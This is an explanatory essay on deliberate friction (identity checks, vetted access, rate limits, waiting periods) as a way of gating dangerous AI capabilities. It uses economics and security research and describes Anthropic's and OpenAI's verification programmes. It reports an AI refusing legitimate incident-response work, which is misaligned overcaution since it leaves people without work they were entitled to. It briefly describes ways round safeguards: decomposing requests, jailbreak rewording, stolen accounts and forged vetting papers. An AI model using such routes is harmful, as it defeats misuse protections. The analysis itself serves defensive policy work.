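# Deliberate Friction as a Safeguard for Dangerous AI Capabilities

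## What is deliberate friction, and does it break a rule of good security design?

Deliberate friction is cost, delay or effort added on purpose to make a capability harder to reach without forbidding it outright. The idea also applies outside computer security. In *Friction-In-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*, Frischmann and Benesch argue that online platforms need rules that restore some friction, and their simplest example is a time delay before a social media post goes out. AI companies now use friction to guard model capabilities that could do serious harm if misused.

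Suppose someone asks an AI model for a working exploit for a known flaw in a common piece of server software. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to make a program do something its owner does not want, such as let a stranger in. A security tester at a hospital might send this request to check whether last week's repair worked. A criminal who wants to break into the same hospital might send it word for word. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, classes exploit development as "high-risk dual use" and holds that the honest case differs from the harmful one in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. The request alone cannot establish either fact, because anyone can type in a false claim.

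The company can answer everyone, refuse everyone, or add friction by asking for something that the tester will supply more readily than the criminal. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it meant to refuse everyone until it had better ways to limit access to people it knew to be legitimate. By late 2026, it was using friction on several models, offering exploit development to customers it had approved for a level called Red Team Access.

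### Which capabilities, and where the model runs

Most of the worry is about AI systems that can find and exploit software flaws or help with biological or chemical weapons. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a review of AI in research, relays the conclusion of the International AI Safety Report 2026 that general-purpose systems can provide detailed information relevant to developing such weapons, including laboratory instructions and help when an experiment goes wrong. As with exploits, the same capability can be used for good or harm, since a system that can identify a harmful biological mechanism can also identify a therapy. Requests that could serve defence or attack, depending on who makes them, are called dual-use requests.

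Few people propose friction for everything a model can do. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) ties it to capability. Anonymous use is acceptable for deliberately limited learning tools, research-grade systems require registration and identification, and only vetted organisations can use frontier systems. The proposal treats locking down low-risk systems as just as much a mistake as opening up every new one.

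Deliberate friction requires the maker to control access to the model, which is possible only for some models. A closed model runs on its maker's servers, and customers send it requests through an app or a programming interface (an API). Because every request passes through a point the maker controls, the maker can ask for a name, count requests, impose a delay, keep a log or close an account. The maker of an open-weight model publishes its files, so anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and retrain it until it stops refusing, all out of the maker's sight. The remaining obstacles are the price of the hardware and the skill to use it, and the maker sets neither. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, limit their argument to assistants behind an API. They note that a case for open-weight models would need another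 basis, such as making society more resilient to the harm.

### Four forms of friction, and what is not friction

Companies have four main forms to choose from, and each costs the user something different.

- A know-your-customer (KYC) check, a practice borrowed from banking, verifies who a customer is and sometimes what they do. The customer pays with anonymity.
- Vetted access, which companies also call trusted access, goes only to people or organisations that a reviewer has approved. The price is paperwork and a credible reason. In tiered access there are several such levels, and stronger proof unlocks more.
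- A rate limit caps how much one account may use in a given time. Someone with a single question never notices it, while someone who wants ten thousand answers has to wait or find more accounts.
- A waiting period is a required delay between asking for a capability and getting it. Everyone waits equally long, but the delay hurts most for those who want the thing now.

A refusal differs from all four because no amount of effort will get the user an answer. In mid-2026 Anthropic made this distinction for its Opus and Sonnet models. It blocked ransomware code and mass data theft with no way to apply for an exception, and it blocked exploit work by default but let users apply through a self-service process to have that block lifted. Users may see much the same error in either case. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security researcher Graham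 Helton describes running into such a block during ordinary work. The error message linked to a form, and Anthropic approved the account for dual-use security work a few days after Helton registered. The delay came from the review and wasn't designed as a waiting period, but Helton still had to wait.

In *Levels of Friction*, the blogger Zvi defends permitting a thing while making it tiresome to get, which some readers will find odd. Zvi argues that legality is a poor guide to what people do. Activities range from automatic through easy and annoying to practically impossible, and people do far more of a thing the easier it is. Zvi holds that one can coherently want something to be available if and only if it is annoying enough to get. The scale also shows that friction and refusal overlap. An application process that only large firms can complete amounts to a refusal for everyone else. A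 refusal that a patient person can get past with a trick of wording, known as a jailbreak, is in practice friction, whatever its maker intended.

### What the 1975 paper asks for

One established rule of security design seems to count against deliberate friction. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for protecting data on shared computers. The last, psychological acceptability, asks designers to make the human interface easy to use, "so that users routinely and automatically apply the protection mechanisms correctly". They reasoned that protection in a shared computer depends on ordinary people setting it up properly for each file, every day. Users make fewer mistakes when the mechanism matches how they already think about what they want to protect. If they have to translate their wishes into an unfamiliar language,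 they make errors that leave files unprotected.

So the principle is about the people who operate the protection. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed attackers separately in the same paper, under the work factor, an idea from physical security that compares the work needed to get past a mechanism with the resources of a likely attacker. Their example is a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. An attacker who has to type each guess at a terminal, at ten seconds a guess, needs about 53 days of nonstop typing to try them all. An attacker with a computer that tests a million guesses a second needs less than half a second. Whether the password is strong enough therefore depends on the attacker's resources.

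Saltzer and Schroeder thought that the work factor applied only imperfectly to computers, because attackers mostly got in by stumbling on a design error and nobody could estimate how long such a search would take. Smith (2012) reports that most analysts and developers now embrace the work factor, but that psychological acceptability is "honored more in breach than observance". Smith's example is passwords, which users are at best resigned to.

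The 1975 paper also suggests a waiting period. Saltzer and Schroeder worried about administrators who could change access to any file, and suggested attaching a "prescript" to that power, meaning a rule that someone must follow before access goes ahead. The system might record who made the change, delay it for a day as a cooling-off period, or hold it until a second person made the same request. These steps would leave room for human judgment and so discourage abuse. The idea was a sketch, and it was aimed at insiders who already had authority, not at strangers asking for it. Still, it shows that the two people who wrote down the ease-of-use rule saw nothing wrong with putting a deliberate delay in front of a dangerous power.

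### What honest people do when security is a burden

The evidence for the rule came later, mostly from research on passwords. For *Users Are Not the Enemy*, Adams and Sasse (1999) collected 139 questionnaires, about half of them from one technology company, and then interviewed 30 people there and at a construction firm. Half of the respondents wrote their passwords down, and the other half left the question blank, so the true share may well be higher. When employers forced frequent changes, people chose weaker passwords, often a name with a number that went up each time. Staff at the technology company worked in teams but had to keep individual passwords, which they thought senseless, so they shared them. Adams and Sasse also found that people who have to get round one rule lose respect for the rest. The sample is small and the data are self-reported, which makes the percentages shaky, but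 the mechanism has held up well enough to shape official advice. A case study in the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, credits work by Sasse and colleagues with informing the government's password guidance.

Adams and Sasse blamed poor communication. Most of their users did care about security when they could see the need, and at the construction firm, where threats were plain to everyone, people handled their own passwords in exemplary fashion. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, drew a harsher lesson: users understand the risks quite well and reject security advice because it is a bad bargain. Advice costs everybody effort every day, while the benefit goes to the few who would otherwise have become victims. For Herley it is worth following only if

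cost < Δp × H,

where Δp is the amount by which the advice cuts a user's yearly chance of becoming a victim, and H is the harm to a victim. Take an attack that hits 1% of users a year and costs each victim ten hours. Even advice that stopped it completely would have to take less than 0.98 seconds a day. For phishing (fake websites that steal passwords), Herley put the yearly victims at 0.37% of users. A minute a day spent inspecting web addresses comes to 365 minutes a year, to avert an expected loss of 2.22 minutes. Herley valued an hour of the time of all American adults online at $2.6 billion, a resource that security experts had been treating as free.

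This seems to apply partly to a gate in front of an AI model, since some differences between the two situations strengthen the argument and others weaken it.

A password rule protects the user who follows it, but a check on people who ask for exploit code protects strangers, so by Herley's reasoning the honest user gains even less from it. However, someone who passes the check gets the capability they came for, while security advice offers no such reward. The harm is also far greater when it involves a weapon rather than a lost afternoon, although Herley warns against reasoning from the worst case when nobody knows how often it happens. Herley prefers to aim the burden at the people for whom it matters, which fits friction on a few dangerous capabilities far better than friction on every user.

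### The tension, and the people it concerns

Honest users cannot ignore a gate as they can ignore advice, but they can get around it. A team can share one approved account, a colleague can pass on results, and an impatient developer can switch to an unguarded model. Each of these weakens the protection, much as sharing a password does. Yet the inconvenience that drives honest users to these shortcuts also deters misusers. Inconvenience alone does not break the 1975 rule, but friction does break it when it burdens honest users so much that they stop cooperating. Friction works only to the extent that it burdens misusers more than everyone else, which economists call screening.

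How much weight a misuser will bear varies enormously, and four kinds are worth keeping apart.

- The impulsive misuser acts on a mood or a grievance that may pass within days. A delay can be enough.
- The opportunistic misuser would take a harmful capability if it lay within easy reach, but has other things to do. Modest effort, or having to give a real name, may send this person away or on to something easier.
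- The determined misuser has a fixed aim and will spend weeks or months on it, rewording requests, opening new accounts and borrowing identities. Friction slows this person down and may leave traces for an investigator.
- The state-backed misuser has staff, money and convincing paperwork, and perhaps a capable model at home. Friction by itself buys little here except time.

Clymer and colleagues show how a company could measure this friction, in effect calculating a work factor for AI. Testers first try to get harmful answers past the safeguards, and the company records how long each success takes. If an account ban would have interrupted a tester, the company adds the time a misuser would need to get past the identity check and open a new account. Experts then estimate how likely an attempt is to succeed after a given amount of work and how much time would-be attackers are willing to spend.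 The company combines these figures to estimate the expected harm with the safeguarded model available, then subtracts the harm expected without any model to find the risk the model adds. The model doesn't help an attacker if getting past the safeguards takes more time than its answers save.

The estimate covers only some potential misusers. Clymer and colleagues model a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and count an attempt only once that person has spent more than two weeks on it. This excludes impulsive misusers and most opportunistic ones. The estimate also excludes state-backed groups, because the argument assumes that the assistant adds danger only by helping novices. The result depends on how much time these novices would be willing to spend, which experts had to judge because nobody can survey them.

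## How can one obstacle turn away misusers and keep honest users?

When a company puts a check in front of exploit development, everyone who asks has to pass it, and the company hopes that the misusers will be the ones who turn back. Economists studied this kind of sorting decades before AI companies needed it, because governments face the same problem when they give benefits to the poor. Officials cannot see how poor each applicant is, and some applicants are better off than they admit.

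### Ordeals

Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, used the word "ordeal" for a burden, such as tedious paperwork, that people must bear to qualify for a benefit and that has no use of its own. In their example, one person would gain 100 units of well-being from a payment and another would gain only 10. If qualifying reduces either person's well-being by 11 units, the needier person still applies, for a net gain of 89, while the other would lose 1 and doesn't apply. The payment goes to the needier person without officials having to examine anyone.

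Those two people face the same burden and differ in what they stand to gain. An ordeal can also sort people who value the benefit equally, provided it is harder on those it is meant to deter. Nichols and Zeckhauser suggest that a public insurer might do well to pay medical expenses only for patients in hospital. People who are very ill mostly want to be there anyway, so the rule burdens them little, while people with minor complaints would find it a nuisance. The rule can still burden someone who is seriously ill. Medicaid, the American public health insurance for poor people, would cover a girl with viral encephalitis only if she stayed in hospital, although she preferred to be at home and hospital care cost much more. President Reagan had the requirement waived for her.

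An obstacle that deters whoever has the least to gain is a poor safeguard for dangerous capabilities. A criminal who expects a ransom from a hospital may value a working exploit far more than a tester who wants to confirm a repair. If a check burdened them equally, and they had the same alternatives, the tester would give up first. The obstacle therefore has to burden misusers more than honest users. Requiring a real name does this, because it takes the tester a few minutes but exposes the criminal to arrest. A long questionnaire that either of them could fill in does not, because it takes both the same evening.

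Nichols and Zeckhauser show that restricting the people a program is meant to help can leave them better off. Suppose one worker has a wage of 2 and another has a wage of 1, and the government wants to move money from the first to the second but can see only their incomes. The high-wage worker could work less and pass for the low-wage one, so the payment must be small enough that pretending isn't worthwhile. If the low-wage worker may earn as much as they like, the payment can be at most 1.25. The low-wage worker would then choose to earn more than 4. If the government instead pays only people who earn 3.6 or less, the high-wage worker would have to work even less to qualify. Pretending becomes less attractive, so the payment can rise to 1.575 without tempting them to do it. The low-wage worker's well-being rises from 3.454 to 3.500, and the high-wage worker loses less than the low-wage worker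 gains.

An application process for an AI model can similarly leave a tester better off, even if applying takes an afternoon, when the company would otherwise refuse exploit work to everyone, as Anthropic at first intended with Claude Fable 5.

### When people stay and when they leave

Nichols and Zeckhauser's applicants could either apply or go without. Someone who uses an AI model can also go elsewhere, so the choice depends on a third quantity. A person stays with a service if

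v − c ≥ a,

where v is the value of the service to that person, c is what the friction costs them, and a is the value of their best alternative. That alternative may be a rival model, a hired expert or simply giving up, which counts as zero. People therefore put up with friction until it costs more than v − a, the margin by which the service beats the next best thing.

An invented example shows why this margin matters so much. Suppose a tester and a criminal each value a model's exploit help at 100. The tester could do the job by hand, at a value of 60, and the criminal could use an unguarded model, at a value of 90. A check that reduces the value of the help by 20 leaves it at 80 for both, so the tester stays and the criminal leaves. But the criminal still gets nine tenths of the original value from the unguarded model. If that model didn't exist and the criminal's best alternative were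 worth only 10, the reduction would have to exceed 90 to drive the criminal off, while the tester would leave once it exceeded 40. Misusers leave most readily when they lose least by leaving, so the number who leave is a poor measure of the harm prevented.

Friction drives away honest users for the same reason it drives away misusers. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, turned to an open-weight model to investigate a break-in after Anthropic's Opus refused the work. A refusal is the most extreme form of friction, but modest friction is enough to lose an honest user whose alternative is nearly as good.

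Vetted access adds the chance of rejection. Suppose an applicant expects to pass the review with probability p, and will fall back on the alternative if rejected. Applying is then worth p × v + (1 − p) × a − c, which is at least a when

p × (v − a) ≥ c.

Someone who expects to fail has little reason to put up with even a small inconvenience. A reviewer who can catch most false claims therefore deters people from submitting them, as long as those people know they would probably be caught.

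### Two field tests with opposite results

Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Targeting*, tested this kind of obstacle in 400 Indonesian villages. The government was extending a cash programme, worth about $130 a year for six years, to roughly the poorest 5% of households. Officials could not see income directly, so they used a test of about 30 questions about things like the walls of the house and whether the family owned a motorbike. In 200 villages picked at random, officials followed their usual procedure of listing households that seemed poor, visiting them and enrolling those who passed. In the other 200, households had to apply in person at a registration site, travelling up to a few kilometres and waiting to take the test. This cost an average household about $1.70 in time and money.

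Alatas and colleagues found that poor households applied far more often than rich ones. The application rate was 61% for households at the 5th percentile of consumption, 39% for those in the middle and 10% for those at the 95th percentile. Among the poorest 5%, 16% received the money where they had to apply, against 7% under the usual procedure. In the richer half, which should have received nothing, the share was 1% instead of 2.5%. Recipients in the villages with applications consumed 21% less than recipients elsewhere, but that estimate is based on only 159 households. When the comparison is made within areas, the gap falls to 11% and is not statistically significant. A later survey raised the number of recipients to 904 and found a gap of 18% to 19%, which was significant either way. The procedure still excluded many poor households, since about four in ten of the very poorest never applied.

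The experiment also varied the distance to the application site, which averaged about 0.3 kilometres in half of the villages with applications and about 1.8 kilometres in the other half. Somewhat fewer households applied where the site was farther away, though the drop was only marginally significant, and Alatas and colleagues found no sign that the rich dropped out faster than the poor.

Both results make sense if households decided whether to apply mainly by p, their chance of qualifying. For a household with median consumption, that chance was 3.6%. Alatas and colleagues estimate that better-off households stayed away mostly because they expected to fail, so a small obstacle was enough and a larger one did not improve the sorting. Households could predict this partly because fieldworkers had held village meetings about the sort of questions they would be asked.

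In the United States, making disability benefits harder to apply for disproportionately put off people who would have qualified. Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, studied the closing of 118 Social Security field offices, whose staff help people file disability claims but do not make the medical decisions. They compared areas whose nearest office closed with areas whose office closed several years later, before and after each closing. Applications fell by 10% and the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16%. The success rate of those who still applied therefore fell by about 7% (0.84 / 0.90 ≈ 0.93), which would not have happened if the closings had mainly put off people with weak claims. The closings most affected people with moderately severe conditions and little education.

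Deshpande and Li estimate that crowding at the remaining offices explains 54% of the fall in applications, while longer drives explain only 4%. Yet the average wait grew by less than five minutes, and the average claim took only 3.4 days longer to process. Deshpande and Li put the social cost of the office closings at 5.4 times the benefit, although the closings are a net gain if only the most severely disabled count as deserving.

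Both countries tested applicants after the obstacle, so the presence of a test cannot explain the difference, but the kind of burden may. The Indonesian households lost some time, whereas the Americans lost help with long forms and medical records, which matters most to people who find paperwork hard. In an appendix, Deshpande and Li show that Nichols and Zeckhauser's result reverses in their own model if the ordeal takes mental effort and so burdens the needy more.

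The two studies also made different comparisons. Alatas and colleagues compared having to apply with not having to, while the office closings made an existing application process harder. The closest Indonesian parallel to the closings is therefore the longer trip, which did not improve the sorting either.

An experiment in the United States suggests that the hassle of applying for benefits does sometimes keep out people with less need. Deshpande and Li report that when Finkelstein and Notowidigdo helped people enrol for food stamps, the average recipient was healthier and received a smaller benefit.

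For a company that vets its customers, the evidence favours a light application followed by a review that misusers expect to fail. Longer forms would probably work less well, because a state-backed group can assign someone to fill them in, while a lone researcher without a legal department may resemble the American claimants. The Indonesian result also depends on the wrong applicants having a low chance of passing (p), which convincing false papers would raise. Welfare offices had an advantage that an AI company may lack, since households could not get the same payment elsewhere without checks.

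### Charging computation for email

Security researchers tried to design their own ordeal for junk email. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1992) wanted to "restrain, but not prohibit" access to a shared resource, which is close to the definition of deliberate friction. Under their scheme, the sender's computer must solve a puzzle built from the message, the time and the recipient's address, and the recipient's mail program discards any message without a correct answer.

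The puzzle has to be fairly hard to solve and very easy to check. In Dwork and Naor's simplest version, the sender receives a number x and a large prime p, and has to find a number y whose square leaves the same remainder as x when divided by p. Checking an answer takes one multiplication. Finding one takes about log p multiplications, or roughly a thousand for a prime 1,024 binary digits long. The designer can adjust this gap, for instance so that a puzzle takes ten seconds to solve and a hundredth of a second to check. Solving many puzzles together must also not reduce the work per puzzle, so that sending a million messages takes a million times as much computation as sending one.

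Every sender must do the same computation for each message, but a message is worth more to an honest user than to a spammer (a sender of bulk junk mail). Ten seconds of computing matters little to someone writing to a friend. A spammer makes a tiny fraction of a cent on each message and would need a great many computers to send them all. Dwork and Naor also allowed for honest bulk mail. For a fee, a trusted agent with a secret shortcut could solve the puzzles with little computation for approved mailings, and recipients could exempt anyone they heard from often.

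The scheme turned out to leave too thin a margin between spammers and honest users. Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. They estimated that spammers might charge up to 0.1 cents a message, as they had in the past. A machine sending 2,000 messages a day would then earn $2, about enough to cover its cost and the spammer's wage. Holding a machine to 2,000 messages a day would take a 43-second puzzle. The average machine sent about 60 honest messages a day, so the limit would be 33 times normal use. But spammers would buy fast machines while honest people used what they had, and even with the best puzzles then known, the fastest machines were four times as quick as the slowest. That cuts the margin from 33 to 8.

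Laurie and Clayton then dropped the assumption that spammers pay for their own machines, since spammers were already sending mail through hijacked computers. If spammers controlled a million of them, keeping spam down to 1% of honest mail would mean limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, with a puzzle that takes 346 seconds per message. The margin would then fall to about 4.

Averages also don't show how a limit would affect heavy senders. Laurie and Clayton examined one weekday's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. Although 93.5% sent fewer than 60 messages, many sent their mail in bursts. Spread evenly over the day, the two limits come to 83 and 11 messages an hour. The looser limit would have hindered 5% of honest customers and the stricter one 13%. Laurie and Clayton concluded that the scheme would need a gap of many orders of magnitude between what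 honest senders and spammers could do. According to an article on CircleID, Dwork later agreed that hijacked machines had made the scheme unusable.

In terms of the choice rule, a spammer who hijacks a machine shifts c to its owner, while an honest sender bears all of c. Misusers with stolen accounts avoid friction on AI models in the same way, because the account's owner has already passed the check.

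The proposed fixes all reduce the number of honest senders who must do the work. Adam Back, who had invented a similar puzzle system, suggested requiring it only for first contact between strangers. Laurie (2004), in *Proof-of-work analysis*, replied that this might change the calculations but would add many complications. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, proposed requiring work only for messages that a filter already classifies as spam. An AI company could likewise add friction only when its monitoring flags a request. That would spare most customers, but the hospital's tester would still face it, since the tester's request may match the criminal's word for word.

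### A worked example of net harm

A check that is burdensome for misusers can still fail to reduce harm, because some of them carry on elsewhere. The following example is invented, and its numbers are not estimates.

Suppose 100 misusers use an AI service that has no identity check. The company monitors use and stops 40 of them. Each of the other 60 does one unit of harm, for a total of 60. The company then adds an identity check. In response, 30 misusers give up, 50 switch to an unmonitored model, and 20 stay. Monitoring still stops 40% of those who stay, so 12 do harm. The harm done by the 50 who switched depends on how much the other model helps them compared with the original.

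| Help from the alternative | Harm by those who stay | Harm by those who switch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check added | – | – | 60 |
| 60% as much | 12 | 30 | 42 |
| 95% as much | 12 | 47.5 | 59.5 |
| 100% as much | 12 | 50 | 62 |

The check removes almost a third of the harm when the alternative is weak, but almost none when the alternative is 95% as good. When the alternative is equally good, the check leaves the world slightly worse off than no check would.

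Friction can increase harm because the company was already stopping some of these people. The 30 who give up would have done only 18 units of harm, because monitoring would have caught 12 of them. The 50 who switch would have done 30 units under monitoring and now do up to 50. A switcher gets a worse tool but escapes the monitoring, so switching increases the expected harm once the alternative gives more than 60% as much help. Switchers escape monitoring most completely with open-weight models, which they can run out of the makers' sight.

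Write m for the share of misusers whom monitoring stops, g for the number who give up, d for the number who switch, and q for the help the alternative gives as a share of the original. If monitoring catches the same share of those who stay as before, the check reduces harm when

q < (1 − m) × (1 + g/d).

In the example, the threshold on the right-hand side is 0.6 × 1.6 = 0.96. If the company monitored nothing, m would be 0 and the threshold would be 1.6, so the check could backfire only if the alternative were far better than the original. If monitoring stopped 70% of misusers, the threshold would fall to 0.48, and sending misusers to a rival half as good would do damage. A check that sends misusers elsewhere is therefore riskiest for companies with the best monitoring. The threshold also depends on g. With the example's original monitoring, it would be about 0.69 if only 10 gave up and 70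 switched.

A real check would also change some things that the example holds fixed. Real names might make monitoring more effective, since a banned customer could not easily return. If the company caught 70% instead of 40% of the 20 misusers who stayed, they would do 6 units of harm, and the total would be 56 even if the alternative were equally good. But the misusers who stay are probably more determined and harder to catch. If monitoring stopped only 10% of them, they would do 18 units, and an alternative 95% as good would bring the total to 65.5. The example also treats all misusers as equally dangerous, which makes the check look better than it is, because those who give up are more likely to be impulsive or opportunistic and would often have done less harm than the rest.

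Nobody has measured these inputs for people who misuse AI. A company can count the accounts that leave after it adds a check, but it cannot tell which of them belonged to misusers, or whether those people gave up or went to another model. It can count the misusers it stops but not those it misses, so even the 40% would be a guess. Researchers have measured how often people switch in other fields, but those studies covered different goods and different people.

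Clymer and colleagues come closest to quantifying the choice, but they call their estimate a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also assume that novices who run into safeguards make the same requests in the same order and just take longer, so nobody in the model switches to another assistant.

How much an alternative model helps is probably the easiest input to measure, because testers can give both models the same tasks, but the result will change whenever someone releases a stronger open-weight model. It is much harder to find out what share of people give up and what share switch, because the company can't see what they do after they leave.

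## What must users now do to reach the most dangerous AI capabilities?

In December 2026, paying customers of Anthropic and OpenAI can use very capable models, but both companies give help with breaking into computer systems and with advanced biology only to people and organisations they have approved. What an applicant must show depends on the capability, the company, and whether the applicant is one person or an organisation.

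### From a flagged request to an answer

A model would probably refuse an open request to help a virus escape the immune system, but a patient misuser can split that request into a series of ordinary-looking questions. One might be which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise, which a vaccine researcher also needs to know. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes that companies refuse such questions by default and answer them for users who have supplied evidence that is hard to fake, such as a government ID or a professional certificate, instead of relying on what users say about themselves.

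In this design, the company and its expert advisers first sort sensitive knowledge into categories and choose the proof required for each. For dangerous microbes, Wybitul suggests requiring nothing for basic knowledge, an ID check for gene-editing protocols and a biosafety certificate for details of viral surface proteins. Each exchange with the model then goes through the same steps.

1. A classifier, which is an automated system trained to recognise certain kinds of content, checks whether the exchange falls into a restricted category.
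2. If it does, the system looks up which proofs the user has supplied.
3. If the user has the right proof, the model answers. If not, the system refuses and names the proof that is missing. When the classifier is unsure, the system can log the exchange more closely and hold the answer for an extra safety review.

Anthropic and OpenAI follow this outline loosely. They approve an account or a team's workspace and loosen the safeguards there. Their classifiers also check more than what the user types. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories. A security analyst might therefore trigger a block just by uploading a suspicious file.

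Anthropic also sends some flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. When a classifier flags a request for an exploit on Opus 5.5, the system can send it to the older Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that wrote the reply. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may also refuse. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that on Fable 5 and 5.1, flagged security requests may go to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5. API customers have to set up this rerouting themselves.

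Rerouting gives a blocked user a better alternative within Anthropic's service. A tester who gets a decent answer from Opus 4.8 has less reason to switch to a rival, and a misuser who settles for that answer stays on a service Anthropic can monitor.

Anthropic also charges for requests that its biology classifiers block before any answer appears, in order to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It doesn't charge for security requests blocked at the same point, because it bills only in the areas where its classifiers make the fewest mistakes. A misuser who tries thousands of wordings pays for every blocked attempt, while an honest biologist pays for an occasional classifier error. Dwork and Naor proposed a similar obstacle for junk email, but the difference in burden between misusers and honest users looks much wider here.

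OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows the effect of approval with an example. A user asks GPT-5.5 for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a common tool for building websites, and supplies only links to two public descriptions of the flaw. An ordinary account gets a warning that points to the application page, or an offer of safer help, such as a script that checks whether a site runs an affected version. An approved account gets the exploit and instructions for using it, but it too gets a refusal if the user then asks for a test on a live website. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group under stronger verification, builds a tool to attack the live site.

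OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not intend it to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5. Approval therefore mainly gave users access to abilities that the public model already had. Wybitul expected separate models for different users to be impractical, since a company might have to maintain dozens of them. But a model that differs mostly in what it refuses is presumably cheaper to make than one with different knowledge.

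A company deciding whom to approve can follow a strategy called differential access, which means shaping who can use a capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. The company would promote low-risk capabilities to everyone, require checks for riskier ones, and deny the most dangerous to all but a few. It would also consider how much other people depend on an applicant's security work and how well the applicant can keep the tool out of other hands. Misusers could get in with an honest customer's stolen password, so the companies ask about an applicant's logins and devices as well as their purpose.

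### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Since October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has offered approved customers three levels of access for security work. Every level includes the same models, among them Opus 5.5 and the Mythos models, which Anthropic first gave only to a small number of vetted partners. Anthropic relaxes the safeguards to a different extent at each level. Customers can review their own code or fix known flaws with the ordinary models, without joining the programme.

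Much of this work is penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. A red team is a group that does this by imitating real attackers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming that flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |
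| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

To get Defense Access, applicants must verify their identity, describe their security work and accept the terms. They must also confirm that they use multi-factor authentication (a login that needs more than a password) and replace their API keys at least every seven days. An API key is a secret code that lets a program use the model, and anyone who copies it can use the model too. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will stop accepting API keys for Defense Access and will require a login that a fake website cannot capture.

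Red Team Access comes with more conditions, and meeting them doesn't guarantee approval. The organisation must confirm that it runs background checks, controls the devices its staff use and restricts outgoing network traffic. It also needs outside evidence of its work, and the amount depends on how well known it is. An established testing firm can qualify with a single item in its own name, such as full membership of the international Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams or a recent credit for reporting a flaw in the public CVE catalogue. A company with an in-house red team must document its security programme, name the team's lead, supply evidence of the team's skill, such as professional certificates, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test.

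Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access in depth with the US government. Applicants must show that they are authorised to test such systems and explain which tasks Red Team Access still blocks. Operating critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, isn't enough to qualify, and Anthropic directs most operators to Defense Access. Members of Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic first shared Mythos, move to Specialized Access without a new review for current models.

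An honest purpose may not be enough either. In October 2026 Anthropic said it also considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel the organisation to hand over access. It is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These criteria seem aimed at state-backed misusers, whom friction would barely slow, and they let Anthropic refuse access outright.

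Approved users must still let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse, unless their organisation already has an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. By default, the programme also requires human review of requests that automated checks flag. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service doesn't yet support that review, so Anthropic has kept most Bedrock customers out. At every level, Anthropic still prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent, and it can narrow or withdraw access.

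### Three applicants

Three invented applicants show how differently the same scheme can treat people who all call themselves security testers. The first is a bug bounty hunter, who looks for flaws in companies' products and reports them for a reward. The second is a testing firm with four employees and no industry accreditation. The third is an impostor who wants exploits for extortion and has put up a convincing website for a fake testing firm.

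The hunter has a paid Claude plan and applies as an individual. They show a passport or another government ID, may have to take a selfie, and describe their work. Public links, such as a profile on a bug bounty site, help as evidence. If all goes well, a decision comes in about two days and the new access turns on automatically.

The hunter can now get help with malicious software and with checking whether a suspected flaw is real, but still can't get help developing exploits, because individuals can apply only for Defense Access. It is hard to say where confirming a flaw ends and developing an exploit begins, so the hunter may discover the limit by being blocked. Anthropic warns that even approved users will see some refusals for permitted work. For more access, the hunter would have to apply as a firm. One recent CVE credit in the firm's own name might be enough, so a one-person company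 could in principle qualify.

The small firm needs exploit development for its daily work, so it asks for Red Team Access. It has none of the items that would identify an established firm, so it must supply all of the following.

- A business registration at least a year old
- Public information about its testing services
- At least two testers with certificates in offensive security
- A client reference from the past 12 months, or a test report or work contract with the confidential parts removed

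Anthropic aims to finish this review in two weeks, but in late 2026 it was taking longer because of high demand. The firm may get Defense Access while it waits.

Even Red Team Access wouldn't let the firm work for its clients, since approval covers only an organisation's own code and systems. To test clients' systems, the firm needs a separate approval, which it can apply for once it has any level of access. The target for a decision is about a week. The firm has to explain who operates the model and have a company officer sign off. Clients may receive reports that the firm's staff have checked, but may not prompt the model or see its raw output. If the firm starts serving clients without this approval, Anthropic can remove it from the programme. A large company that tests only its own systems, such as a bank with its own red team, doesn't need this approval and so faces less paperwork than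 a specialist testing firm.

The impostor also asks for Red Team Access. The website meets one of the four requirements, since Anthropic accepts a firm's own site as information about its services. A newly registered company would fail the age test, although a criminal might buy an older company. The certificates are harder to fake, because Anthropic prefers links it can check independently, such as an issuer's directory, and the names have to match the people or organisation under review. It says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The test report may be the easiest to forge, because an honest firm would also black out most identifying details.

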